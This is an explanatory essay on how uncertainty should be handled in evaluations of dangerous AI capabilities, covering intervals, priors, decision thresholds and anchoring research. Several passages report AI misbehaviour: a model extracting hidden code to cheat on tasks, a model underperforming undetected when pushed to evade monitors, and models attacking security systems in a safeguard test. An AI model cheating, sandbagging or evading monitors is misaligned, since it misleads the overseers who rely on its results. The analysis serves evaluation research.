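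Repeated runs of the same tasks can also add little information. *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's short account of its statistical method, reports that models always solved some tasks on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and never solved others. A statistical model that allowed for this extra variation between tasks fitted the results better than one that didn't. In the extreme case, where a model solves each task either always or never, five runs of 20 tasks contain no more information than one run of each.

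In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared methods for computing intervals by simulating 80,000 sets of results with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions. The usual formula, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 independent questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Intervals from resampling the results, which METR does in a more elaborate form, also contained the true value less often than stated. When the questions came in families, only a Bayesian model that accounted for those families reached the stated coverage at every question-set size.

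That comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions that the method assumed. When they tested cases where the assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. Miller's advice to use the standard formula is sound for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but tests of dangerous capabilities often have a few dozen tasks, and the objection applies at that size.

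Hierarchical models get some of their precision from assumptions. The model in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) assumes that results are equally correlated within every family. If some families contain near-duplicates and others don't, its standard error can differ from Miller's. Such a difference is a sign that the assumption may be wrong.

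Default settings are also assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the AI Security Institute that uses a hierarchical model to end tests once estimates are precise enough. Its default prior gives a 95% probability that a typical task's success rate is between 5% and 95%. This is harmless for most benchmarks, but for a dangerous skill that a model shows once in 200 attempts, the prior starts the analysis well above the true rate, and the evaluator needs a lot of data to overcome it.

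### When every attempt fails

If a model fails all 20 attempts, the usual formula gives 0% with an interval of zero width, as though the evaluators had proved that the model can't succeed. A better approach is to find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures. A model with success rate $p$ fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

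$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, gives 13.3% for 20 failures, so choosing between these two methods makes little difference.

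In Gekker and colleagues' example, the dangerous level was a 10% success rate. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, which is affordable at the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 per run. Ruling out a 1% success rate costs about ten times as much.

The upper bound is valid only if the 20 failures are independent. Suppose they came from five attempts at each of four tasks, and the model either can or can't do each task. The evaluators then have only four independent results, and the upper bound for the share of such tasks that the model can do is 53%. Arithmetic alone therefore can't answer Gekker and colleagues' question about how many similar tasks a model must fail. The bound also applies only to the computing budget and other conditions of the test.

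### What stays outside the interval

Adding tasks narrows an interval but doesn't reduce an error that affects every task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that standard intervals leave out the variation due to prompt wording, the model's randomness setting and the choice of judge model, so coverage gets worse as the data grow. Suppose that rewording the prompt typically moves a score of around 50% by 5 points, and the evaluators use a single prompt. With 100 independent tasks, an interval labelled 95% contains the average score across prompts about 83% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, that falls to about 45%, because the interval is narrower but the error from the prompt is the same size.

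Time horizons show how large the errors left out of the interval can be. The table combines METR's list from March 2026 with three results from the preceding sections and METR's June evaluation.

| Source of error | Inside the usual interval? | Effect on a time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
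| Errors in the human task times | No | Perhaps 30% lower at the frontier, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Mistake in the fitting procedure | No | Up to 20% lower for recent models once corrected |
| Scaffold | No | Under 1 hour or 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Token budget | No | About 40 minutes or 4 hours for one model's 80% horizon |
| Treatment of cheating | No | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
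| Kinds of task that nobody tested | No | Unknown |

The mistake in the fitting procedure was a penalty on steep curves, which METR effectively removed on 3 March 2026. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. METR's intervals couldn't reveal this error, because METR had refitted every resampled set of results with the same penalty. A 20% change is small compared with the width of the intervals, so most of them probably contained the corrected values. But the error widened the gap between strong and weak models, so it made the trend look steeper.

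Errors in the human task times also bias horizons upward. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely the ones whose lengths METR overestimated most, so models that solve them look stronger than they are. To estimate this effect, METR added artificial errors to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. When METR also excluded the public tasks, the horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

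METR stresses that such an extrapolation is very uncertain and still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of error. It found that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the intervals, which is reassuring, but this is largely because the intervals are so wide. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

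When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures, the interval around its estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those runs or counting them as successes gave estimates outside that interval. Excluding them also left no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, which helps explain why the interval around the resulting estimate was so wide.

None of the three rules is clearly right. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and copying an answer is weaker evidence of ability than working it out. But a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it, so counting the attempt as a failure may be too harsh. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of the task affect how often models cheat, so the three figures might have been closer together or further apart with different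 instructions. Reporting all three figures is better than reporting one with a wider interval.

### A prior centred on the expected score

Bayesian methods let evaluators include an expected score in the calculation and see exactly how an anchor of a given strength would change a range. For example, if a model succeeds in 14 of 20 independent attempts, the 95% interval with a flat prior is roughly 48–85%.

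Now suppose that the evaluators expected 30%, from a trend, and trusted this expectation as much as 100 earlier attempts. Their prior is a Beta(30, 70) distribution, equivalent to having already seen 30 successes and 70 failures. Updating it means adding the new results to these counts:

$$\text{Beta}(30 + 14,\; 70 + 6) = \text{Beta}(44, 76)$$

The interval is now roughly 28–45%, which excludes the observed 70% and doesn't overlap with the flat-prior interval. The prior has moved the middle about 30 points towards the expected score and halved the width. The calculation is correct given the prior, but if the expectation was wrong, the interval is as misleading as one from an evaluator who anchored on 30% without noticing.

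Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors throughout so that only the results determine the interval. They accept that an informative prior can tighten an interval, but warn that the knowledge needed to set one is usually unavailable or unreliable. Luettgau and colleagues view priors more favourably because setting them forces analysts to state their assumptions. Both points apply to METR, which relied on expectations when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol but gave them no numerical weight, so a reader can't calculate how much they affected the conclusion.

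A Beta(30, 70) prior is justified if evaluators fix it before seeing the results, if it rests on evidence with different flaws from the new test's, and if similar past expectations have been accurate enough. The prior puts the true rate between about 21 and 39% with 95% probability, so about 19 in 20 past expectations should have been within nine percentage points of what later tests found. Evaluators will rarely have enough cases to confirm this. Even if ten out of ten past expectations had come that close, the zero-success formula, applied to misses, would still allow a miss rate of up to 26%.

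A second check, which needs no history, is to calculate how probable the result is under the prior. Here, the chance of 14 or more successes in 20 attempts is less than one in 1,000. When a result is that improbable, the evaluators should suspect the prior, and look for cheating or a fault in the scoring, before they combine the prior with the result.

They can also vary the weight and see whether the conclusion survives:

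| Weight of the expected 30% | 95% interval after 14 successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| Flat prior, no expected score | 48–85% |
| 10 attempts | 39–74% |
| 20 attempts | 35–65% |
| 50 attempts | 30–53% |
| 100 attempts | 28–45% |

Once the expectation is given a weight of 20 attempts, equal to the test itself, the interval excludes the observed 70%. If a danger threshold were set at 50%, only the heaviest weight in the table would put the whole interval below it, and the evaluators would have to defend that weight.

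The result changes a lot if the evaluators allow for the possibility that their expectation is wrong. Suppose they give the Beta(30, 70) prior a 90% chance of being appropriate and a flat prior 10%. The 14 successes are about 74 times as probable under the flat prior, so the test raises the flat prior's probability from 10% to 89%, and the combined interval is roughly 33–85%. If the model had succeeded in 6 attempts, as expected, the Beta(30, 70) prior would have kept nearly all of its influence.

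## How does a range enter a decision about a danger threshold?

A developer can't tell from an interval of 33–85% whether a model has crossed a danger threshold of 50%. The developer needs a rule for turning a range into a decision, and the choice of rule determines how much harm a faulty range can do. Take the two evaluators who reported 25–60% and 30–40% for the same hacking ability, and suppose their developer must strengthen its safeguards at 50%.

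| The developer adds safeguards if | Range of 25–60% | Range of 30–40% |
|---|---|---|
| the middle of the range is above 50% | No | No |
| the middle is above 40%, a safety margin of 10 points | Yes | No |
| the upper end is above 50% | Yes | No |
| the lower end is above 50% | No | No |

Shifting the range can change the decision under any of these rules. Narrowing it around the same middle can change the decision only when the rule uses one of the ends, and under the upper-end rule it makes a model look safer.

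The right rule depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of restricting a harmless one. A developer that wants the lowest expected cost should add safeguards when the probability $p$ that the model is above the threshold satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

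If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold reaches 5%. This is the upper-end rule applied to a 90% interval, which normally leaves 5% of the probability above its upper end. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should act at 50%, which usually means looking only at the middle of the range. OpenAI and Anthropic define most of their thresholds in words, so their staff first have to judge what a score means for the threshold.

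### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes two capabilities, either of which puts a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it sets no score for either. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human involvement. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

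OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI based this on expert assessments and internal tests from the preceding few days. The post gave no scores, interval or probability, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's staff thought Critical capability was a remote possibility or an even chance. OpenAI still tightened its security, extended its monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It acted on the upper end of what it thought possible, which seems right for measures that a company can later relax.

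OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

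These are successes, so they support a lower bound, and the text of the announcement gives no interval around them. An interval would not have settled the main question, because going from one browser and one operating system to "many hardened real-world critical systems" takes expert judgement, however precise the scores are. Even a perfect record on 20 independent tasks would only show, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 86% on similar tasks, and 20 flaws in one piece of software are not independent.

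As part of its case for releasing the model, OpenAI published 95% intervals in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for how often Astra refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). These intervals describe the safeguards, not the dangerous capability. In another safeguard test, OpenAI tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but the text of the announcement doesn't include the number of tests, so a reader can't calculate how high Astra's true rate could still be. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

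### Claude Opus 5.5 and two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

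Anthropic resolved its doubt about the CB-1 threshold in favour of applying safeguards. In public summaries of its tests, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. The company treated Opus 5.5 as passing because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had conservatively treated as passing.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied on experts' overall judgment. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and experts who probed it for dangerous help found that it still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human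 experts.

Anthropic thus treated doubt differently for the two thresholds. Uncertainty about CB-1 led it to act as if the model had crossed that threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also expressed some uncertainty about CB-2 but concluded that the model was below the threshold. A stricter upper-end rule could have led to the opposite conclusion. The difference matters less in practice because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded biology safeguards that limit access to research capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

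Anthropic's judgement on automated AI research comes closest to a numerical rule. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. The summary gives no interval, but with simple pass-or-fail scoring, a 95% interval would reach 85% only if the test had the equivalent of about 11 or fewer independent tasks. Chance is therefore less of a concern than whether 85% is the right mark or whether better elicitation would raise the score. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of development attributable to AI, and external tests by METR were consistent with its conclusion.

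| Decision | Main basis | Published range for the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, August: Critical not ruled out | Early tests and expert assessments | None in the announcement |
| Astra, September: Critical | Successful attacks in tests and expert-led work | None in the text of the announcement |
| Opus 5.5: CB-1 | Similarity to models already treated as CB-1 | None in Anthropic's summary |
| Opus 5.5: below CB-2 | Expert probing and comparison with Mythos 5.1 | None in Anthropic's summary |
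| Opus 5.5: below the AI research threshold | 55.8% against a mark of 85%, and the pace of development | None in Anthropic's summary |

Anthropic often uses one model's result to judge the next. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it found the model roughly as capable as Mythos on thresholds Mythos had not passed, and concluded that Opus 5 had not passed them either. Anthropic later judged two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, partly by comparing them with larger ones, and used only automated tests for Haiku's weapons assessment. Comparing models saves effort and is sound if the new model is weaker in every skill that matters, but a general comparison can miss exceptions. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new ones.

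Comparisons also pass on mistakes. If Anthropic misjudged the reference model, it may misjudge every model it considers similar. A series of small changes could also cross a threshold without any one of them looking important. Mythos 5.1 improved modestly on its predecessors in automated tests of novel weapons skills, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. Fresh expert testing, which Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, is the best protection against missing this kind of gradual change.

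### What developers leave unexplained

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that developers usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety when the models often score well. A developer may report that a model beat human experts on a biology test and, a few lines later, that it is not dangerous, without saying what score would have changed the verdict. Thezvi similarly complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes" with Opus 5, since models had saturated the autonomy tests.

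In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that addresses this problem for chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should explain how each test relates to a threat and what performance would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability. They should also describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and human baseline, report the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty, and explain how the results led to their conclusion. STREAM doesn't set thresholds or provide a verdict on whether a model is safe. A developer could follow it fully and still make a poor judgement, but outsiders would have a better chance of spotting the mistake.

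The 85% mark for AI research partly meets the request, because readers know which score would have worried Anthropic. Expert judgements are harder to report this way, and some biological details should stay secret. The number of experts and how much they disagreed seem safe to publish, and both matter. If ten independent experts all find a model inadequate, up to 26% of similar experts could still disagree, by the same formula as for ten failed attempts.

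### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

Intervals and expert panels help rule out a capability only if failures are evidence of inability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability. A failure depends on the prompts, tools and training that the evaluators tried, and evaluators have no principled way to know whether they found the best ones. Somebody may later succeed with the same model.

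The main example is a test of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A confidence interval around the original 5% would not have included 71%, because the difference came from the tools and not from chance.

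The best reply is that, to rule out misuse, evaluators only need to know what a particular attacker could get from the model with a given budget and in a given period, which may be much less than the most the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and they expect evaluators to do better against amateurs than against states.

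A bounded claim might be that an amateur with $10,000 and ordinary access will not, within six months, succeed at more than 10% of attacks of a certain kind. It can fail because the test results were lucky, or because attackers elicit the model better than the evaluators did. If $\alpha$ is the chance of the first failure and $\varepsilon$ the chance of the second, the total chance of failure is at most

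$$\alpha + \varepsilon$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the claim could be wrong up to 15% of the time. More test runs reduce only $\alpha$. To reduce $\varepsilon$, evaluators have to strengthen elicitation, including with larger computing budgets, or limit the claim to a weaker attacker or a shorter period.

Such claims also expire. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), attackers have the same access as evaluators and no time limit. METR's judgement that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours covered only six months, so it did not rule out someone getting more out of them later.

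This reply works less well when the danger is the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, and might deliberately do badly in tests. OpenAI reported that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. Because OpenAI set up that behaviour, the result doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but it does make an unexplained failure on a test less reassuring.

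### How gaps in testing delay detection

Evaluators can also underestimate danger because they have too few tests at the level that matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. A model's true danger is $y_t$, tests above that level always fail, and evaluators report the highest level at which any test succeeded. If $r(u)$ is the rate at which tests detect danger around level $u$, the probability that evaluators detect nothing above level $y$ is

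$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

More tests between $y$ and $y_t$ make the integral larger and a miss less likely. If the detection rate is a constant $k$, the reported level is on average about $1/k$ too low. The model has no false alarms, so the reported level can never be too high.

Suppose the danger threshold is at 5 and true danger rises by one unit per time step, up to 10. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with weak tests that have a quarter of the detection rate. They then make detection much less likely above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lack the resources to write harder tests. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger, falling to 0.1 above level 6, reproduce their results:

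| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Even testing: chance of never detecting the crossing | Almost zero | 8% |
| Even testing: average delay when detected | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Few tests above 6: chance of never detecting the crossing | 9% | 41% |
| Few tests above 6: average delay when detected | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

When tests are already weak, worse testing shortens the average delay in detecting a threshold crossing, because the average includes only the crossings that evaluators detect, and they now miss most of those they would have detected late. Evaluators who reviewed only their successful detections could therefore think their testing had improved.

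The formula also shows how large a safety margin would have to be. To have a 95% chance of a warning by the time true danger reaches the threshold, the developer must act when the reported level is within $m$ of it, where

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

This gives 1.5 units for the strong tests and 6 for the weak ones. Six units is more than the distance from zero to the threshold, so no margin would be enough with the weak tests, and the developer would need better ones.

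Putting all the hard tests above the threshold isn't a solution either. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, evaluators who neglect lower danger levels badly underestimate danger as it rises and may get little warning before it crosses the threshold. The researchers recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests of more severe danger.

The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't fit on one scale. Real evaluations also produce false alarms, for example when an AI model cheats. Bova and colleagues mention that evaluators under deadline pressure may dismiss true warnings as false alarms and write new tests to justify the dismissal, but their model doesn't show how often this happens. Its main lesson is that, even without such bias, evaluators who report the highest danger they have detected will usually be late, and a stable estimate may only mean that they have run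 out of tests.

### Fixing the rule without fixing the result

A developer that can redefine a threshold after seeing the results can avoid almost any unwelcome decision. Anthropic has changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold and calls the change a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the threshold previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

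The difference could matter because a model that can't replace a specialist may still help a team that already has one. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because it can't substitute for scarce expertise, a reason that fits the new wording better than the old. This doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would have crossed the old threshold, or that test results prompted the change. Anthropic has been open about revising its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has separate sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research. But "below CB-2" may still refer to different thresholds in different versions of the policy.

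A fixed threshold may itself become an anchor. Someone who has just read that 85% is the danger mark may estimate a model's ability closer to 85% than they otherwise would. This is a conjecture about evaluators, and the effect could make them too cautious as easily as too relaxed. The reasons for choosing a threshold can also stop applying, for instance if models learn to solve the engineering problems in a test without becoming better researchers. Partly for such reasons, a developer may prefer an overall assessment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an independent summary of its evaluations. This lets staff use more of the evidence, but it also gives them more freedom to reach the conclusion they expected.

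Much of this tension goes away if developers commit to a decision rule without committing to an expected result. For example, a developer could commit to adding safeguards if the upper end of the 95% interval exceeds 50%. If evaluators also forecast that the model will score about 35%, they should be ready to abandon that forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute drafts its expected headline statements before testing, which risks mixing the decision rule with the forecast. It could instead draft a headline for each possible outcome, which would keep the benefits of planning without favouring one result.

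The rule has to cover more than the threshold. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how cheating was counted that a threshold of 40 hours would have been useless without a rule for counting it. The computing budget, the treatment of broken tasks and the choice between the middle and the upper end of the range can also change the verdict. Preregistration, a dated record of the plan made before testing, can settle all of these choices without including a forecast.

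A good rule also includes a procedure for changing it. New evidence about a threat can justify a new threshold, and consistency is not a good reason to keep a bad one. If the rule changes while a model is being evaluated, the developer can judge the model under both versions and publish both verdicts, so readers can see whether the revision changed the decision.

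## Does an expected value make people's ranges narrower?

Evaluators can still have a forecast in mind when the decision rule doesn't use it. The idea that having a number in mind makes people's ranges too narrow comes from psychology, where researchers have tested it mostly on students and online volunteers. None of the participants was evaluating an AI model, so applying the findings to evaluators is an inference.

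### The claim that people adjust too little

The standard account of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). In one experiment, the researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel had shown 10, and 45 when it had shown 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them, adjust away from it and stop too soon.

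Participants in that experiment gave only a best guess, so it shows a shift in their estimates but doesn't test whether their ranges narrowed. Tversky and Kahneman thought the same process also produces narrow ranges when people start from their best guess. Paul Slovic and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary person who has to give a 98% range for the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968. The person uses the population and the lifetime of a car to reach a guess of 900,000, then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand. That range barely allows for the possibility that a step in the calculation was badly wrong.

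In a simplified version of the theory, an anchor $a$ pulls each end of a sound range by the same fraction $\lambda$ of its distance from the anchor. The low end $L$ and the high end $U$ become

$$L' = L + \lambda(a - L), \qquad U' = U + \lambda(a - U)$$

The new width is $(1-\lambda)(U-L)$, and the middle moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the anchor. For the evaluator whose sound range was 25–60% and whose expected score was 35%, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 gives a range of 28–52.5%. On this account, the range normally shifts and narrows together, and it narrows by the same proportion wherever the anchor lies.

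Tversky and Kahneman's own data on ranges were more complicated. One group gave low and high values for quantities such as the future level of the Dow Jones index, and their 80% ranges contained the true value only 52% of the time. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, calculated this figure from the published results. A second group saw the first group's median answers and stated the odds that each was too high. By a similar calculation, their answers were equivalent to 32% ranges that were too wide, since they would have contained the true value 48% of the time. Anchoring can explain both results if the first group stayed too close to its best guesses and the second stayed too close to even odds.

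But nobody had given the first group a number, and its ranges were still too narrow. Each person may have started from a value of their own, though there are other possible explanations. To find out whether having a number causes narrowing, researchers have to vary whether people have one and where it came from.

### Writing down a guess and receiving one

Block and Harper did this in six experiments with 612 people, mostly psychology students. Each person gave ranges for 10 or 12 quantities, some familiar, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and others unfamiliar, such as the area of Singapore. People gave 50% ranges in the first four experiments and 90% ranges in the last two.

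The researchers compared people who gave only a range with people who first wrote down their own best guess. Another group was given another participant's best guesses and could use or ignore them. The table shows the results for unfamiliar quantities from the second experiment onwards. Width is the high bound divided by the low bound, after adding 1 to each. Where a cell has several numbers, they come from separate groups.

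| Before giving the range, people | Stated probability | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| had no instruction to guess | 50% | 3.3, 4.0 | 35%, 35% |
| wrote their own guess | 50% | 3.9, 4.2, 4.3 | 46%, 42%, 47% |
| received someone else's guess | 50% | 2.6, 2.8 | 27%, 33% |
| had no instruction to guess | 90% | 3.9, 3.5, 4.7 | 35%, 35%, 34% |
| made a guess but did not write it | 90% | 3.7 | 35% |
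| wrote their own guess | 90% | 5.6, 4.2, 4.6 | 44%, 45%, 40% |
| received someone else's guess | 90% | 3.3, 4.7 | 31%, 35% |

Writing down a guess increased coverage by roughly 5 to 12 points, whereas coverage should have fallen if a more prominent anchor had narrowed the ranges. In the experiments with 90% ranges, people who wrote a guess also gave significantly wider ranges. With 50% ranges, the increase in width was too small to be significant by itself, and ranges centered slightly closer to the true values may have contributed to the higher coverage.

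The third experiment provides the most direct comparison. In each of 23 pairs, one person produced guesses and the other received them. People who produced the guesses gave ranges with a width of 4.2 and coverage of 42%, while those who received them gave ranges with a width of 2.6 and coverage of 27%. Both members of each pair worked from the same guesses, so the difference must come from how they got them.

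An unwritten guess had no such benefit. In the fifth experiment, people who had to make a guess and keep it in mind did about as well as people who weren't told to guess. Block and Harper suggest that people without instructions may silently make a guess anyway. This limits how far their results count against Tversky and Kahneman, because the comparison group may already have had an anchor. The experiments show that writing a guess down reduces the narrowing, but they can't show how wide the ranges would have been if people had had no starting value.

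People who wrote down a guess may have noticed how little they knew. In the sixth experiment, half of the participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.3 for people with no guess, 3.5 for people who had just written one and 5.1 for people who had received one. Struggling to produce a number seems to make people more modest, and people who receive a number avoid that struggle.

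Receiving a guess shifted people's estimates. The correlation between the guess and the middle of a person's range was about 0.4 in the earlier experiments and 0.53 in the last one, compared with roughly zero for guesses they had not seen. The effect on width was less consistent. People who received a guess gave narrower ranges than those who didn't in the fourth experiment, but not in the sixth, and Block and Harper found no significant difference when they combined the two experiments.

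The experiments also found no significant loss of coverage from received guesses, though they could have missed a moderate one. In the three comparisons for unfamiliar quantities combined, coverage was about 2 points lower with a received guess, with a 95% interval from roughly 7 points lower to 3 points higher. Another student's guess is also weak evidence about the answer, so some narrowing might have been justified if the original ranges had not already been far too narrow.

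The stated probability made surprisingly little difference to how people set their ranges. Without a written guess, coverage was around 35% both for people asked for 90% ranges and for people asked for 50% ranges. The two sets of experiments had different participants, but a 40-point gap in the stated probability should still have had a visible effect on coverage.

In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) also found that people gave wider ranges, which were more likely to contain the truth, when asked for a best estimate as well as a low and a high one. One reason may be that each question makes people consult their memory again, and more samples of what they know give them more chances to capture the truth. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market* (Olson, Twardy and colleagues, 2014) cites this argument from later work by Klayman, Soll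 and others. If so, the form of the question can change the width of the range even when the person's knowledge and any anchor stay the same.

### Does expertise explain the conflict?

Petroleum companies often have to rely on experts' ranges before drilling. In contrast to the previous result, *Cognitive Errors in Estimation* (Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg, 2008), a petroleum engineering conference paper, found that people gave narrower ranges after an initial estimate. One suggestion was that experts and novices react differently to the same question.

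In *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011) proposed that rounding might explain the difference. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100–200. If asked for a best guess first, they might write 100 and then, because they no longer have 100 available as a bound, give 0–200. An expert who thinks in single units can still choose bounds near the guess, so the guess could keep the range narrow, as Tversky and Kahneman predicted.

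Bruza and colleagues tested this on 307 psychology students at the University of Adelaide. The students gave 80% ranges for 20 questions about Australian football and 20 general knowledge questions. About half gave a best guess first. Students counted as football experts if they claimed to know more about football than at least half of Australians, and as general knowledge experts if their average confidence in their answers was high enough. The researchers measured the error, the number of zeros at the end of each estimate, and the width of each range relative to the true value.

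| Group | Width, range only | Width, best guess first | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, more expert | 0.041 | 0.074 | 80% |
| Football, less expert | 0.110 | 0.176 | 60% |
| General knowledge, more expert | 0.109 | 0.150 | 38% |
| General knowledge, less expert | 0.157 | 0.265 | 69% |

A best guess widened the ranges in every group, so even the more expert students did not show the narrowing that Heywood-Smith and colleagues had found. They did give less rounded numbers, as the rounding explanation requires. The remaining question is whether the guess widened their ranges less than it widened those of the less expert students.

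The answer depends on the statistical test. A standard test on ranked data found no difference between more and less expert students on either set of questions. Bruza and colleagues doubted that this test was powerful enough, so they built another that compared the average widths directly. It found a clear difference on both sets. They concluded that a best guess has more effect on people with less expertise. That is true of the absolute increase in width, but on the football questions the more expert students had the larger percentage increase. Since their ranges were narrower to start with, it isn't obvious which comparison matters.

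The students classed as experts in this study also had limited expertise. Fewer than a third of the students rated their football knowledge at or above the middle of the population, and the researchers acknowledge that their cutoff for expertise may be somewhat arbitrary. Rounding could still explain the conflict if professionals use much more exact numbers than knowledgeable students do. Testing that would require asking professionals and novices the same questions, with and without a first guess.

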